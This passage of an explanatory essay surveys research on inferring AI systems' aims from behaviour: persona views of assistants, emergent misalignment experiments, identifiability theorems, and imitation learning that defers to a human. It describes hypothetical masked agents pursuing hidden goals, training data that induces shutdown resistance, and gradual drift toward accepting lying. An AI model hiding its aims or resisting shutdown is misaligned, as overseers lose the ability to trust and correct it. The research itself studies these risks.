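Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an assistant's aims belong to the Assistant. They describe a range of views, including these three:

| View | Where the system's aims come from | What it might do in a very unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Masked agent | The network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them | Stop playing the Assistant and pursue those aims |
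| Router | A simple mechanism picks the character that suits a trained objective | Keep playing characters, but pick them badly |
| Neutral simulator | Only the simulated characters have aims | Whatever it predicts the Assistant would do |

People often draw the masked agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster holding up a friendly face. The shoggoth resembles Yudkowsky's actress, except that its own aims need not be human. The router could also have an alien goal, though a more limited one. For example, if post-training rewarded keeping users talking, the router might switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about keeping it.

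A fine-tuned model's outputs alone may not show which character it is playing. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could play a character who knows and lies, or switch to one who doesn't know because their knowledge ends in 2020. Both characters could give identical denials.

When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. This is some evidence against a masked agent that pursues its aims everywhere, but little evidence about one that acts only when it has something to gain.

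### The coin flip

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a neutral simulator. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant an easy probability problem, one of the model's preferred tasks, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured its preferred task across 50 versions of the experiment, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

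A neutral simulator should give heads and tails equal probability, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own dialogue. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict events that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. None of these explanations requires a goal alien to the Assistant, because the observed preference was the Assistant's own.

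A general reluctance to write harmful text might also explain the example with the water supply. Even outside a conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when the researchers gave it the start of instructions for making anthrax. Researchers could test this explanation with pairs of harmless tasks, one the model likes and one it dislikes. They could also let the coin decide what somebody else has to do. The network's bias should shrink in that case if it is trying to avoid a task.

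### Results that fit less well

Some side effects of fine-tuning do not look like reasonable inferences about a person. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model detects malice in these answers, but few people with odd musical tastes are malicious.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 innocent answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The model then said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those 90 examples. Inoculation, which here meant adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, nearly eliminated this when the model was tested without the instruction. When tested with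 it, the model called itself Hitler close to 100% of the time. It also did so in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters. This looks more like a reaction to familiar words than an inference about who is speaking.

Fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to play characters, as well as change which one it plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when answering questionnaires in character. Inside one of these models, Qwen3-235B, the personas differed along fewer dimensions after the training.

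Language models also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the network, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might give a character the wrong figure. This explanation is plausible, but it makes their account harder to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could count as a poor performance of a human-like character. They also warn that features inherited from human text may be the easiest to interpret, which would make the internal evidence look more favourable to their account than it is.

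### Explaining and predicting

In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that the account would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so a model that stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm it. Roberts and Pashler made the same complaint about theories in psychology. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples contain flaws inserted for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary accidents, and that the opposite of the bird-name result would have been harder to explain. The reader largely accepted the point about birds but maintained that real programmers often write such code.

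In the worked example with Bayes' rule, this dispute is about the factor of 9. Strict updating also has trouble explaining why the model gave misaligned answers only 6% to 20% of the time, since 6,000 examples should have made malice almost certain. A malicious character might hide its malice in most answers, but Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't support treating fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

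The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance, and *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) has since made this easier to test. The paper presents 6,575 small training sets that look ordinary but cause unrelated behaviours in models trained on them, such as resisting shutdown. For 64 of these sets, machine learning researchers who read some of the data predicted the side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct 86% of the time on the same sets.

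If side effects followed from the kind of person who would write the answers, people ought to predict them fairly well. The low human score is some evidence against a simple version of this account, but not strong evidence, because Ye and colleagues built the collection to be surprising and the language model's score shows that the data contain useful clues. Ye and colleagues mention two rival explanations: ordinary learning from the details of the data, and the geometry of the model's internal representations. A good test would use each explanation to predict the side effects of the same training sets and compare their accuracy.

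### Beyond any character in the text

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now but argues that it will not make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) safe. No training text records how a real superintelligence behaves, so reward training would have to extend the Assistant's character beyond every example. This process would be very different from human learning and might produce values that people would not endorse. A commenter replied that the motives strengthened during post-training would probably persist, since a model would not suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and start guessing how to behave. The commenter saw a greater danger in a character that had only ever pretended to be good.

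The LessWrong discussion also raised the possibility that reward training gradually distorts the Assistant. The Assistant might first treat a convenient turn of phrase as honest, then accept lying when a task requires it, and eventually resemble no character in the training text. A familiar character could acquire an alien goal this way without a hidden agent behind it.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make their account less useful. They had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured it. Researchers could do so by checking, at successive stages of reward training, whether features learned from human text still predict and control what the assistant does.

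## What theorems say about inferring goals and mechanisms from behaviour

Each test in the earlier cases distinguished between particular mechanisms or goals, such as serial and parallel search, or pleasing the grader and serving the user. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied the more general question of identifiability, which is whether a given kind of data could, in principle, single out one mechanism or goal. The answer depends heavily on what we can assume about the system beforehand.

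### Machines with a limited number of states

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore considered machines that an experimenter can study only by pressing buttons and reading the output. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state determines how it responds to each button.

Suppose two machines have one button each. Machine A has a single state and always shows 0. Machine B uses its four states to count presses and shows 1 on every fourth press.

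| Press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three presses can't distinguish the machines. A thousand presses that all produce 0 rule out machine B, but not a machine with 1,001 states that shows 1 on press 1,001. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but can behave differently in a further experiment.

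If the number of states has a known limit, a finite set of tests can be enough to predict a machine's behaviour. A one-button machine with at most four states passes through every state it will ever reach within four presses, so four 0s guarantee that it will always show 0. With more buttons, if two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of fewer than 2n presses. An experimenter who can restart the machine could therefore try every such sequence and then predict everything the machine will ever do. The experimenter would still not know its mechanism, because a machine can have spare states. For example, Machine A would look the same from outside if it alternated between two states that both show 0.

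Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical. A combination lock with two buttons and 20 states might show 1 only after one of the roughly one million possible sequences of 20 presses. Until somebody enters that sequence, the lock behaves like machine A. A language model runs on a computer with finite memory, so its number of states is limited, but the limit is far too large to help a tester.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that safety tests may fail to single out one hypothesis about a model's aims. The conclusion is hard to dispute because rival hypotheses that fit the test results are easy to construct, but it doesn't show that any of these rivals is likely.

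### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function, the number it assigns to each situation, from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. Let R list the reward of each situation, and let γ, a number below 1, set how much less a future reward counts. The table P_a gives the chance of moving from each situation to each other one after action a, and P_π gives the same chances for the actions the agent actually takes. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

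(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards if it carries on as it does. The condition therefore means that the agent could never do better by switching to action a for one step.

Suppose a worker can stay in one of two rooms or cross to the other, and always goes to the right-hand room and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left). Rewards of 0 for the left room and 1 for the right satisfy it, as do 0 and 100, or 5 and 5.

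Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh show that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Giving every outcome the same reward also fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter can remove the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in a small number of well-chosen environments.

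For example, suppose a worker likes coffee best, then tea, then water. If the reward for coffee is set at 1 and for water at 0, tea is worth 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know that. The experimenter offers a choice between tea and a machine that gives coffee half the time and water otherwise. The worker takes the tea, so tea is worth at least 0.5. When the machine gives coffee 75% of the time, the worker chooses the machine, so tea is worth at most 0.75. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about 0.001. Moving the lamp in the warehouse is the same kind of experiment, because it changes where the robot's usual actions lead.

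Agents that choose somewhat randomly can reveal more, because the probabilities of their choices carry information about how much better one option is than another. For an agent that follows a rule like exp(β × value), with β = 1, the reward for an action equals

log probability of the action + value of the current situation − γ × expected value of the next situation

In a single environment, one can choose any value for each situation and calculate a reward that fits the behaviour, so one number per situation remains free. A second environment adds a second equation for the same reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a harmless constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition. With |S| situations,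 the two environments involve 2|S| unknown values, and the equations must determine all of them except for that constant.

### Opposite goals that explain the same behaviour

These results assume that the agent is optimal, or that it is random in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. Take a worker who carries boxes to the loading door but always leaves the last one behind:

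| Account | What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | every box at the door | sensibly, but with a poor memory |
| Reversed | no box at the door | by the same process, aimed at the opposite of what the worker wants |
| Perfectly rational | exactly what happens, including the box left behind | always the best action |
| Without aims | nothing | by fixed responses |

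The accounts can each be completed so that they all predict the same action in any given situation, so neither more observations nor new environments can distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof even assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward, and argue that it doesn't help:

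1. A program for any correct account becomes a program for the person's behaviour with a short addition that runs the planner on the reward.
2. Another short addition turns a program for the behaviour into the perfectly rational account or the one without aims.
3. These two accounts are therefore nearly as short as the shortest correct account.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short addition, so the forgetful and reversed accounts have nearly the same length.

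The forgetful account is probably longer than the perfectly rational one, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, partly because people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

An account that is nearly as short as another can still be much less probable. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, an account ten bits longer is about 1,000 times less probable. But such small differences in length depend on the programming language, and nothing guarantees that they favour the sensible account.

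The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to help the worker and has to decide whether to bring the last box to the door. It makes no difference to predicting the worker, just as the programmer's correction made no difference to the outputs of Flanagan's machine. The result is therefore a bigger obstacle to working out what people want than to predicting what an imitator will do. It also shows that calling the lamp the robot's goal assumes the robot is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, one could claim that the robot wants to avoid the lamp but is very bad at doing so.

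Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people agree in their judgements of one another, they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and sufficient data will be enough to infer preferences. For instance, if people choose what they prefer more than half the time, a worker who picks coffee over tea on 80% of days prefers coffee. This assumption rules out the accounts in which the worker prefers tea or has no aims, but it doesn't fix the strength of the preference. If the probability of choosing a drink is proportional to exp(β × value), coffee is worth 1.39 more than tea when β is 1, but only 0.14 more when β is 10.

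Overly simple assumptions about how people make mistakes can also mislead. If we assume that mistakes are purely random, we will conclude that a worker who leaves the last box behind every day doesn't want to deliver it. If we also allow for bad memory, observing the worker in different environments helps us choose between the two explanations. If the worker delivers every box when given a checklist, forgetting becomes the better explanation.

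### The same goal with different beliefs

An agent's behaviour in one environment may not determine its behaviour in another, even if an observer knows the agent's goal and knows that it chooses well. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds and how success correlates with healthy blood pressure. At least two models of the underlying causes fit everything it has seen, but they predict different outcomes if a second drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure. The table shows each treatment's success rate, calculated from the paper's equations.

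| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses treatment 1 for the original patients whichever model it has learned. For patients on the second drug, it chooses treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. An observer who saw it choose treatment 0 might wrongly conclude that it had stopped trying to cure people.

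Past behaviour can still rule out some choices if the new situation was common before. In this example, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 among patients on the second drug is

P₁(healthy pressure and success) + P₀(healthy pressure and failure) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. The original numbers give 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and that among them treatment 1 succeeded 90% of the time and treatment 0 failed 60% of the time. The sum is then 0.81 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.35. Treatment 1 must be better under every model that fits, so the AI will choose it.

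### What a capable agent must have learned

Good performance across many environments reveals much more about an agent's internal mechanism than good performance in one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

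The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and scores a point for carrying one in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day. An experimenter makes it rain artificially with probability p, tells the agent p, and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is q, the total chance is p + (1 − p)q, and a perfect agent takes the umbrella once this exceeds 50%. An agent that switches at p = 37.5% must be acting on a natural chance of 20%. Changing other variables reveals what causes what. For example, an agent that uses a barometer, but ignores it after learning that someone has moved the needle, has in effect learned that barometers don't cause rain.

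The theorem requires the agent to adapt to changes in every relevant part of the environment, and the researchers must know what the agent is trying to achieve. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect this restriction can be removed. If the agent performs slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is only approximately right.

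Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Here a world model means a table of the chances that each action leads from one situation to another. The environment must be finite, fully visible and governed by fixed odds, and the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other. The agent has to handle goals with up to n steps, and on each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

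√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 20 percentage points for goals of 10 steps, 6 points for 100 steps and 1.9 points for 1,000 steps.

To recover the model, researchers give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and see which way it chooses. Suppose a lever opens a door 20% of the time. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the agent has to commit to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. As k is raised, a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 20, which reveals the lever's 20% success rate. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely.

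Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

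None of these results identifies a goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two others, each of which needs two pieces of information to find the third:

| Method | What the researcher knows | What the researcher works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | world model and goal | actions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | world model and actions | goal |
| Richens and colleagues' method | goal and actions | world model |

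An imitator that can carry out a wide range of long tasks on request probably knows enough about the world to make plans no person would make, but this doesn't indicate that it wants to carry out those plans. A firefighter and an arsonist, for example, both need to know how fire spreads. The theorem doesn't reveal the agent's mechanism either. The recovery procedure uses only the agent's actions, so it would work as well on a vast table of correct responses as on an agent that plans.

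### Small errors over a long run

An imitator might be safe even if nobody can identify its goal, as long as its behaviour stays close enough to a person's. But one small error can lead to more, as with the driving network that drifts towards the verge.

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the person would have been in. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong. In a run of T steps, a first mistake at step 1 then makes T steps wrong, a first mistake at step 2 makes T − 1 steps wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is less than T²ε when T is above 1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of T²ε in 2010, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recount in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The table gives the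 expected number of wrong steps for an imitator with ε = 0.1%.

| Steps in the run | Recovers at once | Never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

An imitator that agrees with a person 99.9% of the time on recorded examples could thus get more than a third of a long task wrong. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, the errors of behavioural cloning must grow with the square of the run's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. For example, a one-millimetre deviation that doubles at each step grows to just over a metre after ten steps.

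Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the bound to about Tε when the imitator can recover from its mistakes. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, asking an expert for the right action during training is no better than behavioural cloning, because advice on what to do after an irreversible mistake can't undo it.

### An imitator that asks first

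Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks for help before it acts. Their guarantees, unlike earlier ones, don't assume that the environment restarts, so they cover settings where mistakes have lasting effects. The imitator follows the same rule as the cautious one proposed for limiting reinforcement learning. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person for help. To decide which models are plausible, it weights each one by how well it has predicted the person's actions and ranks them from highest weight to lowest. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

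In Cohen and colleagues' example, a travel agent told colleagues what sort of restaurant to find for each of three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models of the travel agent. For one recommendation, the plausible models gave probabilities between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%. The simulation ran 20 times, with about 12,000 recommendations in each run. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

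The guarantee depends on the true model of the person staying among the plausible ones. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. In the travel example, with α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, this bound is about five in a billion. While the true model remains, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the person would be, so it never does on its own what the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rare, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

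The proven limits are very loose. In the travel example, the bound would allow the imitator to ask the person at every step for about 10⁵⁰ steps, but it asked fewer than 500 times. The guarantee also doesn't prevent harm that the person would have caused, and it requires a person who can answer whenever the imitator asks.

The imitator only has to check whether its models predict the same action, not work out why the person acts. Suppose the warehouse robot has two plausible models of the workers, one in which they walk to the door and one in which they walk to the lamp. When someone moves the lamp to the cupboard, each model gives zero probability to the other's route, so the robot asks. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings the collection won't contain a true model of the person. If every plausible model has the workers walking to the lamp, the robot carries the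 box to the cupboard without asking.
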